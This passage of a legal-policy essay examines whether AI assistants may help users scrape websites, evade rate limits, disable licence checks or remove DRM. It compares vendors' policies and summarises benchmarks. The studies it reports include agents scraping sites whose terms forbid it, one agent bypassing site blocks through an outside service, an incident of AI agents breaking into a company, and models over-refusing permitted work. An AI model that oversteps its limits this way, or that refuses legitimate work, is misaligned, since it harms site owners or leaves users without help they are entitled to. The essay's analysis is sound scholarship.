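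The vendor could point out that the assistant writes new code each time rather than handing out stored copies. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar point in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about the coding assistant Copilot. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* explains that Copilot had not removed authors' names and licence terms from existing code, because its output was new. That reasoning would help little if a vendor were accused of trafficking, since section 1201(a)(2) bans manufacturing a tool as well as passing one on.

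The assistant can therefore still distinguish explanation from code, but only if it considers the whole conversation. It can explain a system and then decline to write the script, much as Kaplan's order left Corley free to discuss DeCSS but not to post it. The number of decisions a person would still have to make to defeat the protection matters more than whether the answer is in English or a programming language. As Touretzky's gallery showed, a numbered English procedure that another program could convert line by line is close to code. A few lines of code that demonstrate a textbook cipher, on the other hand, are close to explanation.

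This approach favours people who can program. They may need only the explanation to unlock the book, whether or not they have any right to do so. The father has the right but still needs the script.

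## What vendors' written rules say

If the father asks Claude or ChatGPT for that script, Anthropic's or OpenAI's own rules also apply. Both companies prohibit customers from using their assistants for illegal purposes. Anthropic also expressly prohibits at least some conduct that breaks someone else's terms of service but no law, while OpenAI's usage policies don't mention such conduct.

A company's usage policy and its behaviour specification can also differ on what is allowed. A model may follow its specification and write a script that the usage policy forbids the customer to use. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract.

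### Anthropic's rule about other companies' terms

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* prohibits infringing other people's intellectual property and violating any other law that applies "in your jurisdiction". The same request can therefore be acceptable from one country and not from another. A British customer who copies a film from an unlocked disc to her tablet infringes copyright, so using Claude to do it would break the policy, while an American could at least argue fair use.

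A separate section prohibits bypassing security controls, such as authentication systems, without authorisation. Neither rule clearly covers someone who only breaks a website's terms, because a breach of contract does not normally violate the law. But Anthropic also prohibits conduct that would "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", which it lists among fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices.

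According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, this version bears an effective date of 12 November 2026. The rule about other platforms is fairly recent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, prohibited illegal activity and unauthorised access but had no rule about other companies' terms and no general ban on infringing intellectual property. Anthropic added both later. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced new rules from 15 September 2025, mentioned neither, but it summarised only some of the changes, so the rule about other platforms may date from then.

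Read literally, the rule is very broad. Someone who asks Claude to embellish his dating profile may be getting around the dating site's terms. Justice Barrett used nearly the same example in *Van Buren* to explain why breaking a website's terms should not be a federal crime. Anthropic's rule has the same problem of scope, though the consequences are much milder because Anthropic can only restrict the customer's access to its own products.

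A customer could argue for a narrower reading, because to *circumvent* terms suggests evading them, which is not quite the same as breaking them. The owner of the price-comparison site would evade the retailer's cap by opening six accounts to get six daily allowances, but if he openly ran a slow scraper that the terms forbid, he would break them without obviously evading anything. The rest of the list, which includes spam, phishing, forged documents and pyramid schemes, also suggests that Anthropic had abuse in mind.

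This reading has two problems. Anthropic prohibits circumventing "guardrails" as well as terms, and the word "terms" would add nothing if the rule covered only technical barriers. The same list also includes submitting AI-assisted work without proper attribution, which is much less serious than forging an identity card.

The examples of prohibited use in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* mostly involve evasion or disruption. The guidance covers *agents*, assistants that carry out tasks by operating websites and programs. Customers may not use them to run multiple accounts to evade detection or get round a platform's safeguards, to overwhelm servers, or to enter another person's account with stored credentials without authorisation. The section on unauthorised data collection is about personal information and surveillance. Nothing in the guidance resembles a script that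 reads a few hundred public prices overnight, though Anthropic states that its examples are not exhaustive.

On the literal reading, if the bookshop's terms forbid removing DRM, the blind father may break Anthropic's rule about other platforms' terms by asking Claude to help. He does not break its rule against illegal activity, because American law exempts him from the ban on circumvention. Anthropic makes an exception to its security rules for authorised security research, but none to its rule about terms, even for conduct that a statute specifically permits. I doubt many readers of the policy would expect it to stop him.

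If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit access, or close the account. It also says its real-time safeguards may block requests that do not violate the policy, so a refusal is weak evidence that the user has done anything wrong. A user who does get an answer is not necessarily allowed to use it.

### Claude's constitution

Claude's constitution leaves more to judgement. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 contains only a few absolute prohibitions, such as those on helping with mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and child sexual abuse material. Breaking a contract and infringing copyright are not among them. For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against the possible harm. Claude should consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere,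 and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or help someone who might later choose to cause it.

Anthropic wants Claude to weigh law and property alongside other considerations, without treating either as decisive. The values it lists include the rule of law, people's autonomy, access to information and the benefits of innovation. It wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who follows relevant laws and policies and does not harm third parties for a client, and to respect creators' rights while recognising that most uses of existing works are legitimate. Claude should generally respect a user's choice to do something lawful that endangers only themselves, but this principle is of limited use here because someone else's terms or property are nearly always involved.

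Claude usually cannot check who is asking, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine many people sending the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. If a thousand people asked for a script to record prices from public pages, most would probably want to compare prices, and the few with worse motives could do little damage with it, so the case for helping is strong even if every retailer's terms forbid scraping.

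A request to remove a program's licence check is harder to judge, because the same message could come from a designer who lost her key, a student whose trial has expired, or someone who plans to upload the program. Claude's best response might be to offer help recovering a key, which only the designer could use. If a user states a harmful purpose, Claude may decline something it would otherwise do.

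Under the constitution, Claude could therefore reasonably decide to write the scraper, while Anthropic could still treat the customer's use of it as a violation of the usage policy. Anthropic could avoid this conflict by limiting the rule about terms of service to evasion, deception and overloading, which would also bring the rule closer to its guidance on agents.

### What OpenAI means by "illicit"

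OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services". They also prohibit using the services to compromise or breach another person's system or property, or to attempt to infringe intellectual property. "Breach" evidently means breaking in, not breaking a contract. The policies also ban deceit, fraud and impersonation, which would cover inventing identities to renew a free trial.

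OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule about other platforms. Its ban on circumventing safeguards covers only its own. Whether it prohibits an ordinary breach of another platform's terms therefore depends largely on how one reads the word "illicit", which OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained.

In ordinary English, "illicit" can mean forbidden by law or, more broadly, by rules or custom. In the broader sense, scraping a site against its terms could be illicit even if no statute prohibits it. OpenAI does not define the word in its usage policies or in the rules on illicit behaviour and hazardous information in its behaviour specification, the *Model Spec* (27 October 2025).

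The Model Spec's examples point to the narrower meaning. They include building a bomb, making methamphetamine, shoplifting and copying a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, all of which are ordinarily crimes. OpenAI describes its highest-level rules as mostly aimed at catastrophic risks, physical harm, violations of law and attempts to undermine the order in which the model follows instructions, and doesn't mention contracts. The spec also tells the model never to refuse unless its rules require it, so a refusal based on the loosest meaning of one undefined word is hard to justify.

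An ordinary terms breach is probably not illicit in OpenAI's sense. If so, the owner's price scraper would be acceptable, but a script to enter the retailer's system with a stolen password would not. A request to evade a rate limit is less clear, because it may only break a contract but could also involve lying about who is sending the requests.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users, and an August 2026 revision covered, among other things, teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities. The notes mention no change to the rules discussed here, but both revisions also included minor edits that OpenAI did not list.

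### When a stated purpose changes the answer

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Its rules on illicit behaviour, hazardous information and creators' rights are all at the highest level, *root*, so neither users nor companies building products on OpenAI's models can override them. For example, a software company could not instruct its ChatGPT-based assistant to ignore these rules for customers who want to crack a rival's program.

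Under OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour, the model should refuse to help a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. OpenAI gives the example of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate the bomb's volume if a user simply asks for it, but should refuse if the user explains that he wants to buy enough explosives to build it. It should not say that it cannot help with bombs and then give the volume anyway.

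OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The arithmetic is equally useful to both users, and the second user could do it on a pocket calculator, so the refusal does little to prevent the bomb.

The student with the expired trial could likewise lose help by stating his purpose. If he asks how software vendors enforce trial periods, the model can explain the general idea. But if he adds that he wants another free month, the model has good reason to refuse, because continuing to use the program probably infringes copyright.

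How OpenAI's rule affects the scraper depends on whether "illicit" covers a breach of terms. If it does, the owner of the price-comparison site could lose OpenAI's help by mentioning that the retailer's terms forbid scraping, while a user who had never read them would get the script. The rule would then discourage people from reading terms or being candid about them, which is another reason to prefer the narrower meaning of "illicit".

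OpenAI also tells the model not to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule prevents an answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. For example, it should not ask the designer whether she really bought the photo editor and then refuse if her answer seems suspicious. It may still ask for information it needs to do the work, such as whether the owner has an account with the retailer.

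The purpose of a question can also count in favor of answering it. OpenAI's model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions for carrying them out. OpenAI admits that a thief could misuse the second answer and treats that as a matter for its usage policies. By the same reasoning, the model could tell the retailer's own programmer how scrapers disguise themselves so that she can block them.

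### Hazardous information and the paywall example

Under OpenAI's rule on information hazards, the model should not give detailed steps for an activity that is illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm, even if the request has a historical or educational purpose. Where information also has legitimate uses, the model can still give neutral facts. For example, it may describe the chemical components of methamphetamine in general terms, but not the quantities, temperatures or timings needed to make it.

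For copy protection, this rule sets nearly the same limit as the law on forbidden tools. The model can explain in general how a bookshop's encryption works, but should be wary of giving a complete procedure for extracting the key. But the rule depends on the activity. If the father's decryption is lawful, it is not illicit in the narrow sense, and a procedure for decrypting his own books does not obviously harm anyone's property, though a publisher might disagree about the harm.

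The creators' rights rule is more likely to lead to a refusal. OpenAI requires the model to respect creators and their intellectual property while trying to be helpful. In one example, a user gives the model a link and asks to see a 2020 news article about COVID. The user doesn't mention a paywall, but the model should reply that it can't bypass one and offer to help with the information they want.

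The paywall example is the best evidence that OpenAI's limits extend beyond clearly illegal conduct. The NewsBreak ruling suggests that getting past a paywall is sometimes only a breach of the terms of service. OpenAI's model should apparently refuse to help even then, without examining how the paywall works.

But OpenAI placed the example among its rules protecting creators, so it does not show that every terms breach is off limits. A newspaper article and the retailer's product photographs are creative work, while a bare price is not. OpenAI distinguishes taking creative work from taking other things, so the model could write a scraper for the prices but would decline to bypass protection on the photographs.

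When a user has a permissible goal but asks for prohibited help, the model should look for another way to achieve the goal. OpenAI gives the example of a patient who wants to copy his doctor's signature. The model should refuse, then offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision or where to find a patient advocate. This approach suits the designer better than the father, who may not find an accessible edition of his books.

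OpenAI also lets the model translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that a user supplies, because the user already has it. This permission does not cover correcting instructions meant for harmful or illicit activities, so the model should not fix a broken software crack that a user pastes in just because someone else wrote most of it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the specification, so none of these examples guarantees a particular answer.

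### Other vendors

Most other vendors' policies are closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibits illegal activity and violations of intellectual property rights. It also prohibits abusing or disrupting other companies' services, which might cover evading a rate limit. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

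GitHub's acceptable use policies, which apply to its services generally, are unusually specific about licence checks. They prohibit unlawfully sharing software that bypasses a licence check or extends a free trial. That describes what the uploader wants to do, and would also cover the student if he posted his patch on GitHub. Because the ban is on sharing, it does not clearly apply to code that Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, writes for one person to use at home, though GitHub's general ban on unlawful activity could still apply.

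xAI's 2025 policy requires users of its Grok models to obey the law and respect intellectual property. Meta took a broader approach in the licence for Llama, its family of *open-weight* models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Users may not violate "third-party rights" or overburden a website. A retailer could argue that its contract gives it such a right, although the wording appears alongside infringement and misappropriation and Meta probably had intellectual property mainly in mind.

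Vendors' policies rarely mention the five kinds of request directly. The table below mostly applies their general wording.

| Vendor | Scraping public pages against the terms | Returning after a ban | Evading a rate limit or bot check | Disabling a licence check | Removing DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibited if the rule about other platforms' terms is read literally | Probably prohibited by the same rule | Prohibited; guidance names multiple accounts | Prohibited if unlawful; the rule about terms may also apply | Prohibited if unlawful; the rule about terms may affect exempt users |
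| OpenAI | Probably allowed if no other rule applies | Prohibited if it breaches a system | Prohibited if it involves deceit; otherwise unclear | Prohibited if it infringes copyright or is illicit | Prohibited if it infringes copyright or is illicit |
| Google | Allowed unless unlawful or disruptive | Prohibited if unlawful | Possibly prohibited as abuse of a service | Prohibited if unlawful or infringing | Prohibited if unlawful or infringing |
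| GitHub | Allowed unless unlawful | Prohibited if unlawful | Prohibited if unlawful | Unlawfully sharing a bypass is prohibited | Prohibited if unlawful or infringing |
| xAI | Allowed unless unlawful | Prohibited if unlawful | Prohibited if unlawful or fraudulent | Prohibited if unlawful or infringing | Prohibited if unlawful or infringing |
| Meta (Llama) | Unclear, because of "third-party rights" | Prohibited if unlawful | Prohibited if it overburdens a site; otherwise unclear | Prohibited if it violates the vendor's rights | Prohibited if it violates the publisher's rights |

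More than one vendor's rules can apply to a single request. Copilot and the assistant in JetBrains's programming tools have both offered Claude alongside other companies' models. Anthropic states that its policy applies to end users of products that include Claude, so a programmer who selects Claude in one of these tools may be subject to Anthropic's rule about other platforms' terms, even if he has never visited its website. Whether he has agreed to the policy depends on what he accepted when he signed up for the tool. A retailer faces the same question about agreement when it tries to enforce terms linked in its website's footer.

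Usage rules are harder to enforce for open-weight models. People can run these models on their own computers without an account, so Meta has no account to close and may never learn what they do. Some developers release open-weight models under general software licences, such as Apache 2.0, which don't restrict use.

### How vendors protect their own services

Vendors are much more precise about breaches of their own terms. Anthropic forbids customers to automate account creation, return under another account after a ban, evade payment or resell access to Claude without permission. Customers also need its authorisation to train another AI model on Claude's answers, a practice known as *distillation*.

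OpenAI expanded its equivalent rule in the usage policies it announced in October 2026. Customers may not use its models to help train a system meant as an alternative to OpenAI's. The ban covers writing training examples, choosing which examples to use, and scoring another model's answers if the scores are for training. It applies even if a different company trains the model. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, software development and evaluation within those limits, and an agreement with the company may allow more.

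OpenAI explains that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business, because it applies to alternatives to OpenAI's models and services however safe they are.

A vendor's rules can protect its own limits without protecting those of other companies. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in OpenAI's business terms that forbids customers from bypassing the company's usage limits, so a customer who opens extra accounts to escape OpenAI's cap breaches the contract. But a customer who uses ChatGPT to write a program that gets around a retailer's cap in the same way, without lying to anyone, may not break any OpenAI rule.

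Anthropic is more even-handed on this point, because it forbids its customers to evade either company's limits. Its rule would also apply to someone who uses Claude to collect ChatGPT's answers to train a rival. But Reddit's lawsuit accuses Anthropic of bypassing Reddit's traffic limits, which is the kind of conduct it now forbids its customers.

Other companies have similar protections. Google's general terms prohibit automated access that ignores the instructions in its robots.txt files, and its terms for developers prohibit using the Gemini models to build competing models. Microsoft's consumer terms prohibit scraping its AI services, reverse engineering them or using their data to train other AI. Meta used to prohibit using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, but since July 2024 it has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

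### Henderson and Lemley on enforceability

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce many of these restrictions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they point out that people regularly broke AI companies' terms and that some companies had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction.

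Henderson and Lemley's main argument is that the companies may have nothing to license. American copyright requires a human author, and they argue that it largely does not protect a model's outputs or its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. If anyone may already copy the outputs and weights freely, ignoring the companies' conditions does not infringe copyright.

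The company can still sue for breach of contract, but only if the defendant agreed to its terms. A person who finds ChatGPT's answers on a public website and trains a model on them may have no contract with OpenAI. A customer could also raise the preemption defence that defeated X's claims against Bright Data, though OpenAI could cite *ProCD* in reply.

Henderson and Lemley think the CFAA and section 1201 offer the companies little help. They also expect bans on building competing products to be harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, because private terms can discourage good-faith research and limit competition. They accept that this would leave vendors with fewer ways to stop misuse.

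Their argument is strongest against the restrictions on training and weaker against Anthropic's rule about other platforms. A promise not to use Claude to evade a retailer's rate limit has little to do with copying Claude's outputs, so preemption is a less natural defence. If Anthropic sued the owner of the price-comparison site, though, it would have trouble proving that it had lost anything. Any loss fell on the retailer, which normally could not enforce a contract between Anthropic and its customer.

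But Anthropic does not need a court to close his account.

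## What coding assistants do when they are asked

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,895 popular websites. When a user simply asked for a page, an agent running on Claude scraped almost every site that banned scraping, although Anthropic's usage policy prohibits circumventing another website's terms. Agents running on five other companies' models did much the same.

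### How ScrapeBench works

Imperial and colleagues started with the 3,000 most visited sites in Chrome's data for February 2026. They removed adult sites, sites mainly in languages other than English, and sites inaccessible from the United States. They also removed sites that allowed scraping on certain conditions, such as non-commercial use.

They then collected each site's terms and its robots.txt file. GPT-5.2 searched the terms for a ban on scraping, and a simple program checked the robots.txt files. A site counted as prohibiting scraping if either document did. Of the 1,626 sites that prohibited scraping, 1,024 had a ban only in their terms, 101 only in robots.txt and 501 in both. The other 269 sites had no ban, and 101 of those had no terms. When the researchers labelled a 15% sample by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels about 98% of the time.

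Some of the violations are debatable, however, because the labels are strict. A ban on copying or redistributing content counted as a ban on scraping. So did a robots.txt file that excluded a single named AI crawler, such as ClaudeBot, although the agents in the test identified themselves as AcademicResearchBot. Wiktionary was labeled as prohibiting scraping, though it licenses its entries for anyone to copy.

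The six agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each agent had one tool, which fetched a web page, and could use it up to five times per site. The basic instruction was to scrape the site's landing page, usually its home page. Seven variations added something about the rules, ranging from a hint that most sites have scraping policies to a warning about the CFAA. One of them told the agent to ignore the rules.

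An agent *complied* with a ban if it fetched nothing except the site's terms or robots.txt. If it did the same on one of the 269 sites without a ban, it *over-refused*. GPT-5.2 judged the results and was also one of the models tested, but a judge has little room for favouritism when deciding whether an agent fetched a page.

### Results by instruction

With the basic instruction, compliance was near zero for five of the six agents. Each left less than 5% of the 1,626 sites alone (at most 81) and scraped the rest. Grok left 11% alone, or about 179.

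The hint about policies made little difference, and no agent complied more than 5.7% of the time. An explicit order to obey the site's rules raised Claude's compliance to 40.1% and Gemini's to 26.8%. Compliance rose most when the user pasted the full text of the terms and robots.txt into the request. Claude complied on 83.6% of the sites, Gemini on 75.2% and GPT on 73.9%, but Qwen on only 2.9%. With the legal warning added, Claude and Gemini reached almost 86%, Kimi, GPT and Grok about 60%, and Qwen 13.8%.

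Very few people who want a page scraped will paste in the site's terms first, so the basic instruction probably best reflects ordinary use. Imperial and colleagues suggest that vendors could be required to supply reminders of such terms.

The best-known figure in the paper is Claude's over-refusal rate of 98.5%, or about 265 of the 269 sites without a ban. (The conference abstract by Imperial and colleagues gives 98.8%, a difference of about one site.) The rate comes only from the variation that told the agent to ignore the site's robots.txt and terms of use, so it doesn't mean that Claude normally refuses to scrape sites that allow it.

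### Whether the refusals track the terms

An agent that follows each site's rules should refuse often on sites that prohibit scraping and rarely on others. The table compares the two groups for Claude and Gemini. The numbers of sites are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent and instruction | Refused, of 1,626 sites with a ban | Refused, of 269 sites without one |
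|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to obey the rules | 652 (40.1%) | 44 (16.4%) |
| Claude, given their full text | 1,359 (83.6%) | 22 (8.2%) |
| Claude, told to ignore them | 1,621 (99.7%) | 265 (98.5%) |
| Gemini, told to obey the rules | 436 (26.8%) | 34 (12.6%) |
| Gemini, given their full text | 1,223 (75.2%) | 4 (1.5%) |
| Gemini, told to ignore them | 676 (41.6%) | 75 (27.7%) |

Claude, Gemini and GPT can all clearly tell the two groups apart when given the text, and GPT over-refused less than 6% of the time. But when the user told Claude to ignore the rules, it refused almost everything. Imperial and colleagues read its answers and found that it refused without considering whether the site had a ban. They suspect the wording triggered a safety mechanism.

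Claude was therefore reacting to what the user said about the terms, not to the terms. It provides the page if the user never mentions them, but refuses if the user says to ignore them, even when the site has none. This penalises users for being open, much as a broad reading of OpenAI's rule on illicit purposes would. The other agents mostly complied. GPT refused on 11.7% of the sites with a ban, Kimi on 9.5%, Qwen on 1.7% and Grok on 0.6%.

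### Why checking the terms changed so little

In another variation, the user supplied links to the terms and robots.txt. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok opened robots.txt almost every time, and the six agents opened the terms on between 52% and 83% of the sites with a ban. The agents still scraped most of these sites. GPT opened the terms on 82.8% of them but complied on only 14.2%.

Imperial and colleagues had another model review 1,260 violations and sort the agents' reasons for them. The agents gave a reason in only 535. In about 70% of those, the agent had seen no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. In fewer than 1%, it treated the terms as not legally binding. The researchers conclude that agents usually break the rules because they misinterpret them, and seldom because they reject them outright.

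The first reason fits the data well, since 63% of the sites with a ban had it only in their terms. But the test may have caused some of the failures. The fetching tool cut every page off after 8,000 characters, and many websites' terms are much longer, so an agent could open them without reaching the ban. When the user pasted the terms in, the agent saw up to 100,000 characters, so part of the large improvement from pasting may come from seeing the whole document.

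Some links also led to the wrong page, such as the one for Microsoft's terms, which opened a page about recycling. Claude noticed this, said it couldn't verify the real terms, and scraped the site because robots.txt allowed it. Claude also couldn't read the terms of Budget, a car-rental site, because the page loaded them with a script. Robots.txt allowed scraping there too, but Claude declined, saying it was being cautious. The benchmark marks both answers as wrong. Claude made opposite choices with almost the same information, which suggests that it has no settled rule for terms it cannot read.

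On 409 sites, GPT fetched content through an outside service that reads pages on a user's behalf, in some cases after the site had blocked it. The benchmark counts this like any other fetch, but bypassing a block can raise legal questions that an ordinary visit does not.

### The human comparison

Imperial and colleagues also recruited 180 people in the United States and asked each to decide whether to scrape 15 sites. Pressing the button to scrape only displayed a saved copy of the page. With the basic instruction, people declined on 48.9% of the sites with a ban and 38.9% of those without one. With the legal warning, the figures rose to 65.1% and 45.8%, though the increase for sites without a ban was not statistically significant.

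According to the abstract, human compliance is comparable to that of AI agents. This is true of some agents under the legal warning. It is not true under the basic instruction, where people declined about half the time and most agents almost never did. People were also worse than Claude or Gemini at telling the two groups of sites apart, even when people's best result is compared with those agents' results with the full text.

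Reading the terms helped people somewhat. Those who opened them declined on 67.1% of the sites with a ban, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't. But participants received $9 whatever they chose and had no use for the pages. The owner of the price-comparison site, whose business depends on the data, might be less cautious.

### Fetching a page and writing a scraper

ScrapeBench measures whether agents obey a site's documents, not whether they break the law. Imperial and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on scraping may not bind a user who never agreed to it. A site without a ban may still have a claim under copyright or privacy law, so the abstract's description of scraping the 269 sites as lawful is too strong.

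The task was also very small, since fetching one home page for one user is little more than what a browser does. Judge Chen thought no reasonable person would read LinkedIn's ban on scraping as a ban on visiting the site. Agents might behave differently if a user asked for 3,000 product pages every night. Each agent tried each site only once per instruction, so the results don't measure how consistent its answers are.

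More importantly for programmers, the agents did the scraping themselves, whereas a coding assistant usually writes a script for someone else to run, often without opening the site. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) tests agents and script-writing assistants separately on 35 sites, some with logins, anti-bot measures or CAPTCHAs. It concludes that AI tools let novices scrape complex sites they could not otherwise have managed. Assistants must therefore help at least some of the time, but the study is about what novices can achieve, not how often assistants refuse. There seems to be no published figure for how often assistants decline to write a scraper because a site's terms forbid it.

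### Refusals of security code

Requests to unlock a program or file can resemble security research, since both may involve working out how software blocks access. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on security work. The models received three requests about each of 430 pieces of software with known flaws: to find and explain a flaw, to write a *proof of concept* (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an *exploit* that uses the flaw in an attack.

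Three security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. At the main threshold, all 430 requests for an explanation and 157 of the requests for a proof of concept count as safe, and the other 703 count as risky. The boundary is uncertain, because two experts rating the same proof of concept put it on different sides about 18% of the time.

Seven of the models were closed, meaning people can use them only through a vendor's service. Five of these, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, however low the risk. Astra refused only five requests to explain a flaw. Opus 5.5 helped with 37.6% of the safe requests. Since it wrote no proofs of concept, it must have refused about 209 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Together, the three open-weight models refused 15 of 3,870 requests.

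Two closed models refused less often but were no better at distinguishing higher-risk requests from lower-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept and only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, when it should have refused the higher-risk ones more often.

Vendors' filters, not the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Under vendors' behaviour specifications, a model should consider the context of a request, but it cannot do so if a filter stops the request. Saebo and colleagues did not test whether these filters would also stop a request to disable a licence check.

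In tests where the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 helped with 37.0% of safe requests instead of 53.4%, while GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of risky requests instead of 54.5%. An honest user of Opus 5.5 could therefore get less help after explaining who they are, and a dishonest user of GPT-5.6 Terra could avoid a refusal by lying about it.

Excessive refusals can have serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face then found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models.

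### Rules the user has good reason to break

Some users, such as the customer whose photo editor stopped working when the vendor closed its server, have a strong case for breaking a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models take such reasons into account, using 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, all written by an AI model. In most, the rule was plainly unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason to be an exception. The rest were control cases, in which the rule deserved to be followed. The rule came from a digital platform in 130 cases and from the other party to a contract in 26.

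Eighteen model versions from seven families declined 75.4% of the requests where breaking the rule was justified. They helped with 24.6% of these requests and 4.2% of the control cases, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two. They still declined 59.6% of the justified requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the justified cases, the model discussed what was wrong with the rule, but it often declined anyway.

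A more permissive model was not necessarily better at telling justified requests from control cases. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the justified requests but also with a third of the control cases. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. In about 70% of the responses that didn't help, the model that graded the answers recorded a separate concern, such as legal risk to the user, although Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high.

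These results look very different from ScrapeBench's, where agents broke the rules of most sites. One likely reason is that every user in *Blind Refusal* openly asks for help breaking a rule. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 scraped 88% of the sites with a ban even after the user told it to ignore the terms. Fetching a home page may also seem too trivial to refuse.

### Licence checks and DRM

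No published test seems to measure how often assistants agree to disable a licence check or remove DRM. The nearest large body of work concerns malicious software, such as programs that record a victim's keystrokes. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious software. The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts and define their categories differently, so their refusal rates cannot be compared. These rates are even less applicable to a student who wants to get around a photo editor's licence check.

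Young and Moody also mention their own unpublished test of 13 coding models. Their wording is ambiguous, but they appear to mean that the models nearly always refused to explain something harmful but were more willing to write the matching program, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. If so, these models applied the distinction between explaining and building in reverse.

Tests of over-refusal have a similar gap. *PurpCode* (2025) describes two sets of harmless coding requests, of 750 and 589 prompts, that test whether a model refuses work it should do. The larger set consists of requests that only look like cyberattacks. A blind reader's request to unlock his own e-book is different, because whether it is harmless depends on facts the assistant cannot check.

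*WildCode Revisited* (2025) sorts the reasons models gave for refusing to write code in real conversations. One category, covering unlawful activity and intellectual property, was small enough for the researchers to read every conversation in it. However, the category does not separate requests involving cracked software from other illegal requests.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes one relevant answer. A user asked how someone might avoid detection while downloading pirated software. The model declined, explained that piracy is illegal, and suggested free programs, trial versions and student discounts.

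## When the vendor could be liable for the user's breach

The retailer writes to the owner of the price-comparison site to withdraw all permission to use its website, but forgets to disable his trade account. He then asks an assistant for a script that signs in to the account, gets past the retailer's bot check and copies the trade prices and product photographs. The assistant writes the script, and he publishes what the script collects.

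The owner infringes the retailer's copyright and breaches its terms. He probably also violates the CFAA, and he may violate section 1201. He has little money and the assistant's vendor has a lot, so the retailer's lawyers will want to know whether they can sue the vendor instead. They would need to show either that the vendor is legally responsible for the owner's wrong, which is called *secondary liability*, or that the vendor broke the law itself.

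No court appears to have held an AI vendor liable because a user unlawfully ran code that its assistant wrote. The nearest appeals decision about coding assistants is *Doe v. GitHub*. *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the case was about the vendors' own output, not what a user did with it. The retailer would have to rely on cases about video recorders, file-sharing software and internet connections.

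### Copyright from *Sony* to *Cox*

The script copies the photographs onto the owner's computer, so the vendor has not copied them itself. The retailer would need to claim *contributory infringement*, which covers some kinds of help or encouragement.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony for selling the Betamax, a home video recorder that customers used to copy television broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Justice Stevens held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". One such use was recording programmes whose makers didn't mind, and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that he was happy for families to record his show.

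*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that people could use lawfully but mostly used to copy music and films. The Court held that a company is liable for its customers' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. The two companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that lost a copyright case. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. The Court noted that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable. An AI vendor could cite that remark if the retailer complained only that the vendor's assistant should have refused.

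The third case concerned Cox, an internet provider. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

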